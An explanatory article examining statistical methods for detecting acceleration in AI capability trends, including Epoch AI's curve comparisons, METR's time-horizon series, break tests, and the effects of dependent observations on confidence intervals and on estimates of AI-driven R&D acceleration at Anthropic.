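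Each initial training set included at least four or five points for every curve. At each step, Epoch AI computed the RMSE for the next point and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen the six-month RMSE as its main measure in advance, so it could not pick the period that gave the most striking result.

Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index, relative to a single line fitted from 2023 onward. Separate lines for reasoning systems and other systems performed best across these three measures. Reasoning systems started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single line performed best.

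Epoch AI also checked how much the winning curve's lead depended on particular data points. It dropped one system at a time (or a tenth of the series at a time, for daily data) and recalculated the errors. Any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials was also counted among the "best-performing" curves. In a series of 20 systems or fewer, one such trial is enough. Epoch AI calls this technique approximate and doesn't treat it as a formal test.

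Several other accelerating curves did well on each individual measure, and Epoch AI concludes that "we cannot pin down a precise growth rate". This uncertainty matters more to a forecaster than the finding of acceleration. A fit with two lines implies that the pace of progress increased once and then held steady, while a quadratic or hyperbolic curve implies that progress will keep accelerating. Both kinds of model can forecast well six months ahead and still differ by years on when a distant milestone will be reached.

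The win for the two lines also owes something to hindsight. OpenAI released its first reasoning system, o1-preview, in September 2024. The earliest training sets for the ECI and METR's horizons contain no such system, so the two lines can gain an advantage over the single line only later on. Nobody fitting curves in January 2024 would have known to divide the data that way. Cross-validation hides later scores from the curve, but not from the analyst who draws up the list of curves. The dividing line is not perfectly clean either, since developers also began to use more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning during the same months. (Tests for a break at an unknown date, which the next section covers, avoid naming a cause.)

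Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML is an exception because its setup, with five attempts and no outside tools, has not been a focus of recent training. It also notes that the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning systems, so a real break could easily have gone undetected. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can train on the results. Progress in other fields may not have sped up in the same way.

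Epoch AI's list also contains no curve with a ceiling, and the constraints on its smooth curves rule out a gradual slowdown. So although the comparison can show that steady acceleration beats a straight line, it could hardly have shown that progress was levelling off.

### A logistic curve with its inflection in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve, which has a ceiling, to the 15 systems that METR listed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025. The horizons come from METR's original suite. The best-fitting curve has its inflection on 6 June 2025. If that is right, growth in the horizon had already begun to slow.

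They presented this as a reply to Kwa and colleagues, who they said had found an inflection far in the future. In the current version of their appendix, Kwa and colleagues make the more modest claim that it is "essentially impossible" to predict when or whether a plateau will come as long as the data show no levelling off, because the early part of a logistic curve looks very much like an exponential.

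The disagreement comes largely from the scale on which each team measured errors. Kwa and colleagues minimised squared errors in ln(horizon), so a 10% miss counts the same for every system. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so a 10% miss counts in proportion to the square of the horizon. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds and o3 one of about 110 minutes, so a 10% miss on o3 counts about 11 million times as much. In effect, a handful of systems from 2025 determine the whole of Ge and colleagues' curve. For example, giving the November 2023 version of GPT-4 a horizon of zero, instead of the 8.6 minutes METR measured on the old suite, would add less to the total squared error than missing GPT-5's horizon by 10%.

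Fitting the same logistic formula to the seven systems from the first section gives very different results in minutes and in logarithms. In minutes, the curve has its inflection in late August 2025 and a ceiling of between seven and eight hours. In logarithms, it has no inflection, because the logarithm of a logistic curve can only bend downwards and these points bend slightly upwards. The fitting routine therefore keeps moving the inflection later until the curve is indistinguishable from a straight line.

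The log scale is the better choice for METR's data. Squared error in minutes suits someone who cares about absolute errors and believes that all the measurements are equally accurate in minutes, but the errors in METR's measurements are roughly proportional, about a factor of two in each direction. An error of 60 minutes is therefore ordinary for GPT-5 but impossible for GPT-4, and least squares in minutes puts almost all the weight on the points with the largest errors.

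Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because they fitted the logistic curve to minimise this error and METR fitted the exponential to minimise something else. The logistic curve also has the advantage of a third parameter. The errors reveal little about the shape of the trend, because they depend heavily on the fitting target. A more elaborate exponential, which includes METR's as a limiting case, has an error of 2,875. It does so much worse only because Ge and colleagues fitted it to a third target, the passes and failures on individual tasks.

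Later measurements offer a better test. The fitted logistic curve reaches its inflection, which is half its ceiling, on 6 June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later, and METR's figures imply that it had a horizon of about 138 minutes on the old suite. The curve typically misses a point by about five minutes (the square root of 27), so at the inflection the curve must have been below roughly 140 minutes. Its ceiling is therefore below about 4 hours 40 minutes.

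Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last system in the fit. METR (2026) gave it a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the old suite, just above that ceiling. The 95% interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so this estimate alone is weak evidence against the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and the lower end of its interval, about 5 hours, is also above the ceiling.

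However, METR measured Opus 4.6 on the new suite, which it reports raised the horizon of GPT-5 by 55% and that of Opus 4.5 by 11%. Raising the logistic curve's ceiling by 55% brings it to about 7 hours 15 minutes. The headline figure for Opus 4.6 is still far above this, but the estimate from private tasks is almost equal to it. Only METR's May 2026 estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours, is so far above the ceiling that the change of suite can hardly explain the gap. The logistic curve of February 2026 was therefore wrong about where growth would stop, but this does not rule out a later plateau, because a new logistic fit could put the ceiling higher.

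Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which deserves separate treatment. It multiplies two components:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Both components follow logistic curves, and the second applies only to reasoning systems. The estimated inflection dates are 21 November 2024 for base capabilities and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The idea is that reasoning took over as the source of growth when improvements from larger systems and more data ran out, and that gains from reasoning will run out too. A theorem in the paper covers the general case, in which several logistic components with evenly spaced inflections are multiplied together. The product grows exponentially at first, then each inflection it passes lowers the growth rate until the product levels off.

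On this view, extending METR's line means betting that new breakthroughs will arrive in time. This is a fair point that past scores can't refute. But the theorem predicts a trend that bends downwards on a log scale unless new components appear, and METR's data since 2019 have, if anything, bent upwards. The paper's forecast also stays close to METR's until about July 2026, so the data available to either team could not show which forecast was better. METR's original chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, just before the two forecasts diverge. METR's November 2026 results include some capabilities that are still growing exponentially, which is evidence against an early plateau, but those results come from a different set of tasks.

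Ge and colleagues say they aim to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. A later version, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, has the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract repeats this caveat and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The evidence better supports the claim that exponential forecasts are fragile than the title's claim that capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

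### The hyperbolic fit and its error

The same mismatch of scales had already misled an analyst in the opposite direction. In August 2025, soon after METR published its result for GPT-5, a post online claimed that METR's horizons followed a hyperbola:

horizon = A / (t₁ − t)^q

The horizon becomes infinite on the date t₁, and a larger q makes the final rise more abrupt. The fitted date depended heavily on q. It was 6 November 2025 for q = 1, 6 May 2026 for q = 2, and 11 December 2027 for q = 5. The first two dates have passed without the horizon becoming infinite.

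An exponential fitted better than the hyperbola when both were fitted on the same scale. The published code had fitted the hyperbola in raw units and the exponential in logarithms, then scored both in raw units, which made the exponential's squared error about six times that of the hyperbola with q at 2. A reader who checked the code found the mismatch and refitted both in raw units, which cut the exponential's error by a factor of 12, to about half that of the hyperbola. The exponential's advantage was larger with both fitted in logarithms. The original analyst accepted the correction and edited the post.

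The logistic and exponential curves in Ge and colleagues' results also differ by a factor of 12. Fitting on the wrong scale can produce a gap that large, but because the two data sets differ, we can't conclude that theirs would disappear on the right scale.

In the original post, the error kept falling as q rose to 40. If q and t₁ grow together, the hyperbola turns into an exponential, because (1 − rt/q)^(−q) approaches e^(rt) as q increases. The fitting routine was moving the date when the horizon becomes infinite later and later, as one would expect if the data were close to exponential. The analyst kept that date near by assuming that the horizon would become infinite within a few months of reaching a length of one month, which ruled out any q above 3.

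The corrected result does not establish that the trend is exponential either. The reader also tried a double exponential, which forecasts much faster growth but was hard to tell from the exponential by eye, and an S-shaped curve, which forecasts much slower growth and had a smaller error. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* also concludes that the data can't settle which curve is right, so the choice depends on the forecaster's prior beliefs.

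A hyperbola can make more sense if the horizon is defined differently. Another online analysis defined it as the task length up to which a system is more reliable than METR's human professionals. Human success rates also fall as tasks get longer, but more slowly. If the system's success curve becomes as flat as the human one, the two never cross and the horizon is infinite. In that analysis, AICc favoured a hyperbolic trend for this measure and an exponential one for METR's 50% horizon, though both results depended on which systems the author included.

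By this definition, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, a figure the author warned against taking literally. The estimate falls to 36 minutes on the assumption that properly motivated professionals would succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks, rather than the 22% implied by METR's data.

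## Testing whether the trend changed speed

A line with a single bend is the simplest trend that allows for a change of speed. Fitting one is called segmented regression:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ) + residual

The last term is zero until the break date τ (tau), so the slope is b before the break and b + c after it, and the two pieces meet at τ. If the analyst knows τ, ordinary least squares finds a, b and c. Otherwise the analyst fits the equation at many candidate dates and keeps the one with the smallest RSS. The candidates exclude dates near either end of the series, where only two or three points would determine one of the slopes.

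Epoch AI applied this method to the 17 systems that set a record on the ECI between December 2021 and November 2025. It tried 5,000 dates, and 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, which is 1.85 times as steep.

Epoch AI then compared the bend with a single line. The bend lowered AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI converted the difference in AIC into an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of the bend. AICc, which is better suited to so few points, reduces the ratio to about 2 because the bend has two more parameters than the line (the change of slope and its date).

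The size of the acceleration also depends heavily on the oldest data. The first four records date from December 2021 to March 2022, when the top score rose by almost 15 points in 97 days. These scores are the least certain in the series. GPT-3.5, for example, scores 118.6, with an interval from 104 to 122. Epoch AI says its conclusions do not change substantially without the systems from before 2023. That is true of the date of the acceleration and the slope after it, but not of the acceleration's size. Refitting the bend to the 13 records from GPT-4 onwards gives about 1.6 points a year before March 2024 and 16 after it, a tenfold acceleration instead of a twofold one. The early slope is so low because, without the older systems, it is fitted only to the year in which GPT-4 stayed close to the top.

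### Why searching for the date weakens the evidence

The usual way to test an extra coefficient is an F-test, which compares the fall in RSS with the noise that remains:

F = (RSS of line − RSS of bend) / (RSS of bend / (n − 3))

For Epoch AI's 17 records, the RSS is 236.9 for the line and 138.2 for the bend, so F is 10.0. If the analyst had fixed the bend's date in advance, an F above 4.60 would occur by chance 5% of the time, and one of 10.0 or more less than 1% of the time.

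But Epoch AI chose the date that made F as large as possible. Random noise makes almost any series look slightly bent somewhere, and choosing the date this way picks out that bend. With the release dates of these 17 systems, the largest F would exceed 4.60 in roughly one series in five even if the true trend never changed.

The remedy is to compare the largest F with the distribution of largest F values, which the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out in 1993. He published corrected critical values in 2003. His test is called the supremum F-test because it uses the highest F over all candidate dates.

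| What may change at the break | 5% critical value, date fixed in advance | 5% critical value, date found by search |
|---|---|---|
| One coefficient, large sample | 3.84 | 8.68 |
| Two coefficients, large sample | 3.00 | 5.86 |
| Slope of a joined trend, Epoch AI's 17 records | 4.60 | about 9.4 |

The first two rows give Andrews's values for a search that leaves out 15% of the sample at each end. They don't strictly apply here, because his tables are for explanatory variables without a trend, and time is a trend. The last row therefore uses an approximation that goes back to Harold Hotelling's 1939 work, applied to Epoch AI's dates and its rule of leaving out 10% at each end.

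Epoch AI's F of 10.0 barely passes the stricter test. The probability of getting a value this large by chance is about 4%, compared with 0.7% if one ignores the search. This is reasonable but far from conclusive evidence of a change in speed, and it would be weaker if the residuals were positively autocorrelated.

As a robustness check, Epoch AI drew 2,000 new samples from the 17 records, with replacement. The model with a bend had a lower AIC than the straight line in 90% of them and a lower BIC in about 80%. These percentages don't measure the rate of false alarms, because the original records already contain the bend and most samples drawn from them will contain it too. To find that rate, one would have to simulate series from the straight line and count how often the search selects a bend. The resampling is more useful for showing how uncertain the estimates are. The 90% interval runs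 from March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date, and from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method in 1998 to series with more than one break. Their procedure finds the best set of dates for one break, two breaks and so on, then tests whether each additional break improves the fit enough. The critical value rises at each stage because there are more places to search. With one coefficient and segments of at least 15% of the sample, it is 8.58 for the first break and 10.13 for the second. Under that rule, a segment of a 17-point series could have only three points, so the method is of little use until the series are longer.

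### A bend in April or a step in September

In September 2026, Epoch AI described the same change differently, using one line for reasoning systems and another for non-reasoning systems. This pair of lines had performed best in its April 2026 comparison of curves. The reasoning line begins with OpenAI's o1-mini on 12 September 2024. Reasoning systems improved by 14 points a year and the others by 6.

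These lines don't have to meet. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other at 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the older rate. The lines also overlap in time, which a single break date cannot represent, because the older kind of system continued to set records within its own group until GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

The release date of the first reasoning systems is set outside the data, so the analyst does not have to search for a break date and can use the ordinary critical values. The table compares three fits to the earlier study's 17 records.

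| Fit | RSS | F | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bend on 8 April 2024, found by search | 138 | 10.0 | about 9.4 |
| Bend on 12 September 2024, fixed | 159 | 6.9 | 4.60 |
| Step and new slope on 12 September 2024, fixed | 133 | 5.1 | 3.81 |

The fixed dates provide slightly stronger evidence, with a probability of about 2% for both, even though the September bend fits worse than the April one. This advantage holds only if the analyst would have chosen the event without looking at the scores. Someone who notices a jump in the chart and then looks for a release that explains it has still searched, though less systematically. September 2024 is a better candidate than most because many people regarded reasoning systems as a new method when they appeared, but an analyst could also have picked the release of GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

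The step fits about as well as the bend in April, and it may explain why the search gave that date. This kind of segmented regression forces the two line segments to meet. If scores jump in September and rise faster afterwards, the fitted line has to turn upwards before the jump to reach the higher level. Epoch AI's two later lines, when extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning system was available. An early break date is therefore weak evidence against reasoning systems as the cause.

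The two descriptions imply similar future slopes, 15.5 and 14 points a year, but they suggest different things about the next change. If progress in 2024 came partly as a single step, another new method could bring another step, which extrapolating a line would not predict.

### How quickly a detector would notice

Real series contain only one or two possible breaks, too few to measure how reliable a detection method is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested a method on artificial data, where the true break is known. In its example, 600 simulated systems appear over ten years. Their capability rises linearly, with random noise, until the start of 2027, when the rate doubles. Benchmark difficulty rises steadily throughout. Each system takes a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and the method uses only the resulting scores.

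The detector estimates capabilities from these scores, fits a line with one bend to the best systems, and raises an alarm if the later slope exceeds the earlier one by more than a set factor. The experiment used accelerations of two, four and eight times, several noise levels, and cases where either all systems or only a quarter of them accelerated.

With moderate noise and all systems accelerating, the detector identified a twofold acceleration within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every system accelerated than when a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference. The detector found a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold or an eightfold one.

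The detector also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of artificial series without any acceleration, with the rate ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. This makes the quick detections less impressive, because some of them would have happened without an acceleration. It might also help explain why the size of the acceleration mattered so little. If one series in ten really contained an acceleration and the detector never missed one, a 38% false alarm rate would mean that only about 23% of its alarms were correct.

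The high rate is not surprising, since the rule uses only the ratio of the slopes, not their uncertainty. If the search places the bend late in the series, a handful of systems determine the second slope, so it can easily double by chance. A supremum F-test would have accounted for this. The paper calls its method ad hoc, recommends it only for flagging possible accelerations for further study, and suggests that methods from the time-series literature could do better.

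Real data are also scarcer than the artificial data, which have 60 systems a year. The ECI gained only eight records between September 2024 and November 2025. Applied to the real scores, the detector found a break in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year. This increase, by a factor of 1.95, was just under the threshold of 2, so the detector did not raise an alarm. The result agrees with Epoch AI's later estimate, but both rely on largely the same benchmark results, so the agreement adds little independent support.

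### The 2024 kink in METR's series and the UK's cyber trend

METR's time horizons use different tasks, which makes them a better check. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that the doubling time seemed to shorten from about seven months to about four in 2024. Epoch AI ran its segmented regression on METR's series and found a smaller acceleration of 40%, beginning in October 2024. The LessWrong discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* cites a piecewise fit with the break in February or March 2024.

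These estimates all show the trend becoming steeper, but they differ on when and by how much. According to the discussion, the early date counts against the idea that reasoning systems caused the change, because o1-preview came out only in September. As with the ECI, though, a joined line could produce an early date even if the real change was a step in September. The stronger objection in the discussion is that several systems that did not reason step by step before answering already lie on the faster trend, which a step in September cannot explain.

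In a more recent case from cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, shortened its estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks these systems can complete. The estimate fell from 8 months to 4.7, but the institute said in May 2026 that it was too early to call a new trend. Adding a few strong systems to the end of a short series makes a single fitted line steeper whether those systems are the start of a faster trend or merely lie above the old one, so a revised doubling time is not in itself a test for a break.

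Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, on which this system is around seven months ahead of trend. A single system so far above the line could reflect a step, a steeper slope or unusual specialisation, and only results from its successors can show which explanation is right. After a step, the distance from the old line stays the same, while after a change of slope it keeps growing.

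### The bend in Anthropic's index

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its AI systems, use a break analysis to help judge whether AI is speeding up AI research. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which draws on about 300 systems and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It fitted a two-piece line to its record-setting systems and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It placed the break at each of the three systems before Mythos Preview in turn, rather than searching for the best date.

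The later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the break is placed. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of these results, the lowest ratio comes from a break at Claude Opus 4.5, where the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year.

The ratio varies so much because it depends heavily on one new system. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line through its earlier records. A jump of that size adds about 12 points a year to the slope if it is spread over six months, and about 35 if it is spread over two. The same data therefore show a larger acceleration when the break is placed closer to the last system. The next system in the series, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1.0 point above the old line, though it was less capable than Mythos Preview and so set no record.

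Anthropic did not treat the bend as evidence of AI-driven acceleration. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research, based on interviews with the people involved. It called this its most direct evidence but the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details are sensitive, and said that external reviewers had received more of them. It noted that Mythos Preview could not have caused the progress that led to it, so any contribution from AI would have had to come from earlier, weaker systems.

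More data were available by November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of work with access to internal information, estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate includes systems that Anthropic has not released. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7 without the newest of them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

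The unreleased systems matter more than this small difference suggests. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public systems could see a one-time jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise the same rate of progress. He argues that the internal systems rule this out because they keep moving further from the old trend line. A growing gap is the right kind of evidence for a change of slope, but outsiders cannot examine most of this evidence. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

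The result also depends on the analyst's choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that alternative analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's systems gave 1.4. Infobae reports that METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline raises the ratio even if recent progress is ordinary.

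Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI, not to more computing power or other inputs. She concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR also believes that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it considers this figure very uncertain. The slope ratio alone cannot show whether the threshold has been crossed, because its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of 2, and because it compares progress with the average rate of an earlier period, not the fastest sustained rate.

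## Why the observations are not independent

The textbook confidence interval for a slope, the information criteria and the F-test all assume that residuals are independent, so that each new system adds entirely new information about the trend. Capability series violate this assumption in several ways, most of which make a forecast look more certain than it is.

### What a dependent observation is worth

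Suppose the correlation between neighbouring residuals is r, between residuals two steps apart r², and so on, as in the first-order autoregression. Each residual then shares information with its neighbours on both sides. This multiplies the variance of an average by 1 + 2r + 2r² + 2r³ + …, which adds up to (1 + r) / (1 − r). In a long series, the same factor applies to the variance of a slope. The n observations therefore carry roughly as much information as

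n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

independent ones.

| r | What 20 observations are worth | True standard error relative to the textbook one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 13 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 3 |

For 20 evenly spaced points with r at 0.5, an exact calculation for the slope also gives a factor of 1.7. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the true slope less than 80% of the time. Even weak dependence can change a conclusion. With Epoch AI's 17 records, the test for a bend in the ECI gave an F of 10.0, just above the critical value of about 9.4. If r were only 0.2, correcting for it would reduce F to about 7, and the bend would no longer be significant.

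Estimating r from the residuals of a short series tends to give a value that is too low, because the fitted line follows some of the slow swings that would have revealed the autocorrelation. The bias is about −(2 + 4r)/n, so with 20 points and a true r of 0.5, the average estimate is about 0.3. Putting 0.3 into the formula gives about 11 effective observations instead of 7.

The correction fails for the seven METR systems used as an example throughout. Their estimated r is −0.33, for which the formula gives 14 effective observations. But the data are also compatible with an r of 0.4, which would give three.

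Carrying the best score forward to every day increases the dependence. Twenty releases over three years become about 1,100 rows, and none of the added rows contains a new measurement. For the six record-setters among the seven systems, the estimated doubling time is 137 days, with a textbook 95% interval of 106 to 192. Fitting their daily maximum, which has 987 rows, gives 152 days, with an interval of 145 to 160. The second interval is less than a fifth as wide and doesn't contain the first estimate. Neighbouring daily residuals have a correlation above 0.99, so the 987 rows are equivalent to about three independent observations under the formula.

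Epoch AI uses its daily series to compare forecast errors, not to compute such intervals. Its stability check removes a tenth of the days at a time, in consecutive blocks, which is sensible because removing a single day would change almost nothing. But each block covers about 99 of the 987 days, much less than the 476-day plateau that followed GPT-4 Turbo.

### Where the dependence comes from

A list of records is a running maximum, so each value has to exceed the last, which favours lucky measurements. If two equally capable systems have independent errors of METR's usual size, a factor of two in each direction, the higher reading is on average about 20% too high. With ten such systems, the highest is about 70% too high. If the number of systems competing for each record grows over time, so does this bias, which makes the trend steeper. A lucky record is also harder to beat, so later systems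 of equal or slightly greater ability are left out of the series. GPT-4 Turbo counts as a record because its 3.6 minutes exceeds GPT-4's 3.5, although the two intervals overlap almost completely.

Systems from one laboratory share training data, methods and often the same pretrained network. A technique that lifts one system above the trend line will probably lift the next few as well. OpenAI built four of the seven systems and Anthropic the other three, so the series describes the progress of two companies. Results from different companies also rise together when the whole industry trains for the same skills. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that most of METR's tasks of about 1.5 to 3.5 hours involved cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering, skills that developers were already trying to improve.

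All the systems are also tested on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.71 between two systems' success rates across tasks. Much of this arises because every system does worse on longer tasks. But after the researchers subtracted the success rate predicted from task length and each system's horizon, a correlation of 0.38 remained, because some tasks are easier or harder for AI systems in general than their length suggests.

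A few such tasks can strongly affect a model's estimated horizon. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks in METR's original suite took between one and four hours, the range in which the frontier moved during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but none of the six two-to-four-hour tasks, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. These failures pulled its horizon down to 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* also suggests that METR's logistic curve may produce the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee replied that a quite different curve gives the same trend. This answers that objection well but doesn't make up for the shortage of tasks, which a co-author of the original paper agreed was among its main limitations.

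An odd task affects some systems more than others. A misjudged three-hour task hardly changes GPT-4's horizon, because GPT-4 fails nearly all tasks of that length, but it can shift the horizons of all 2025 systems in the same direction and so change the slope of the trend line.

A single system's repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, the correlation between two attempts at the same task is about 0.67. Eight attempts then provide only as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.67), or about 1.4, independent ones. Tasks in the same family also resemble each other, and the 66 shortest tasks in the suite come from only five families.

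Finally, people choose which data exist. A laboratory can hold a system back until it beats a rival's, which removes low scores from the series and makes the size and date of the next point depend on the last one. METR's list of systems is incomplete, and it sometimes tests a system to answer a research question or out of curiosity. Its tasks also depend on earlier results. One of its researchers says that METR mostly writes tasks that current systems cannot do but might manage in one to two years. A standard error can't correct for any of this, because it describes only the data in the series.

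### METR's bootstrap and the interval around the doubling time

METR handles the dependence within one system's results with a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap creates new data sets by drawing from the real one with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. METR first draws task families, then tasks within each chosen family, then attempts at each chosen task. It then recalculates the task weights and refits the logistic curve to get one estimate of the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of these estimates form the confidence interval. Reproducing all of METR's results takes about 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for the bootstrap.

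METR draws whole task families first, which keeps similar tasks together. If it drew single attempts from one large pool instead, it would treat eight attempts at the same task as eight independent pieces of evidence, and the interval would be much too narrow.

METR describes this procedure as running independently for each system. That is fine for the interval around a single horizon, but the uncertainty of a trend across many horizons depends on how their errors are correlated. Kwa and colleagues argue that these errors are highly correlated, because a draw of easy tasks raises every system's horizon. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any single point.

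Suppose the horizon of each of the seven systems has an error of a factor of two in each direction, and the trend is exactly straight. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 120 to 163 days if the errors are independent, and 124 to 155 days if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. The second interval is narrower because the shared part of the errors moves all seven horizons by the same factor and cancels out of the slope. Errors from odd tasks that affect only the newest systems would cancel less.

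Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time by fitting an ordinary least-squares line to log horizon against release date. Their estimate is 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days based on 10,000 resamples of task families, tasks and attempts. Their explanation of the correlated errors makes sense only if each resample uses the same draw of tasks for all systems, but METR later described a separate draw for each system. The published descriptions don't establish which method produced the interval.

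In both versions, every resample contains the same systems on the same dates, and only their horizons change. The interval therefore shows how much the slope might differ if METR had used other tasks of the same kind, but not if developers had released other systems, or the same systems at other times.

That omission can have a large effect. Leaving GPT-4 out of the seven systems shortens the doubling time from 138 to 113 days, while leaving out GPT-4 Turbo lengthens it to 153. METR's bootstrap never leaves out a system. Kwa and colleagues did resample systems in a separate sensitivity analysis of when the horizon will reach one month, but the interval around the 207-day estimate does not include that analysis. They also attribute most of their uncertainty about the one-month date to possible changes in the trend and to differences between their tasks and real work, neither of which the sensitivity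 analysis covers.

The bootstrap seems to measure uncertainty about tasks reasonably well. For systems released since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days on the old suite, with an interval of 129 to 211 days. The estimate on the new suite was 131 days, just inside that interval. This is only a rough check because the two estimates do not cover exactly the same systems.

The textbook interval for the seven systems, 111 to 181 days, is based on the scatter around the line, which includes differences between systems as well as measurement error, but it assumes that the deviations from the line are independent of each other. METR's interval accounts for dependence among tasks but not for variation among systems, so neither interval covers all the uncertainty in the slope.

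### Robust errors, blocks and clusters

The standard remedies for dependent residuals all work best with long series. The most common is an autocorrelation-robust standard error, usually calculated with a formula that Whitney Newey and Kenneth West published in 1987. The analyst keeps the least-squares line but adds the estimated covariances between nearby residuals to its variance, giving less weight to pairs further apart and none to pairs beyond a chosen lag.

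A common rule of thumb limits the Newey–West formula to two lags for 20 points. With a true r of 0.5, those two lags capture only about 70% of the slope's true variance, even if the analyst knows the autocorrelations exactly. Estimated autocorrelations are too low, so the shortfall is larger in practice. For the seven systems, the formula with one lag gives a standard error about 20% smaller than the textbook one, and therefore less cautious, because the estimated autocorrelation is negative.

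A block bootstrap doesn't require a formula for the dependence. The analyst divides the residuals into blocks of consecutive values, draws whole blocks at random, adds them to the fitted line and refits the trend. This preserves the dependence within each block, but it is lost where two blocks meet. With 20 points and blocks of four, each artificial series has only five blocks. Longer blocks would preserve more of the dependence but leave fewer blocks to draw. Irregular release dates add to the problem because blocks with the same number of points can cover very different lengths of time. Among the seven systems, the first three span 713 days, while o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 span 113.

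Clustering standard errors by laboratory allows any dependence between results from the same laboratory, but assumes that different laboratories are independent. For each laboratory, the formula multiplies each residual by its date's distance from the average date and adds up the products. It then uses the spread of these totals across laboratories to estimate the uncertainty in the slope. Econometricians usually want several dozen clusters, far more than the number of companies that have built frontier systems.

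With only two laboratories, the clustered standard error is absurdly small. It is about a ninth of the textbook one, even with the usual small-sample correction, and implies a doubling time between 135 and 141 days. Least squares forces the two laboratories' totals to sum to zero, so Anthropic's is always the negative of OpenAI's, and for these seven systems both happen to be close to zero.

A joint model describes all the sources of dependence at once:

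log-odds of success = ability of the system − difficulty of the task

ability = a + b × date + effect of the developer + deviation carried over from earlier systems

difficulty = f(task length) + effect of the family + effect of the task

This is the best approach in principle, because uncertainty about the tasks passes directly into the uncertainty about b. Nguyen and Fithian call the assumption that all attempts are independent "certainly wrong". Their second model includes the family and task effects, as well as extra correlation between repeated attempts at the same task. But it doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't model dependence along the trend.

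The Bayesian model in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* does include the trend, and it estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. That is about 131 days (113 to 155), compared with METR's estimate of 131 days (107 to 161). According to the analysis, its interval is too narrow because the model treats human task times as known. The close agreement is still mildly reassuring, since it suggests that estimating the horizons first and the trend afterwards has little effect on the central estimate.

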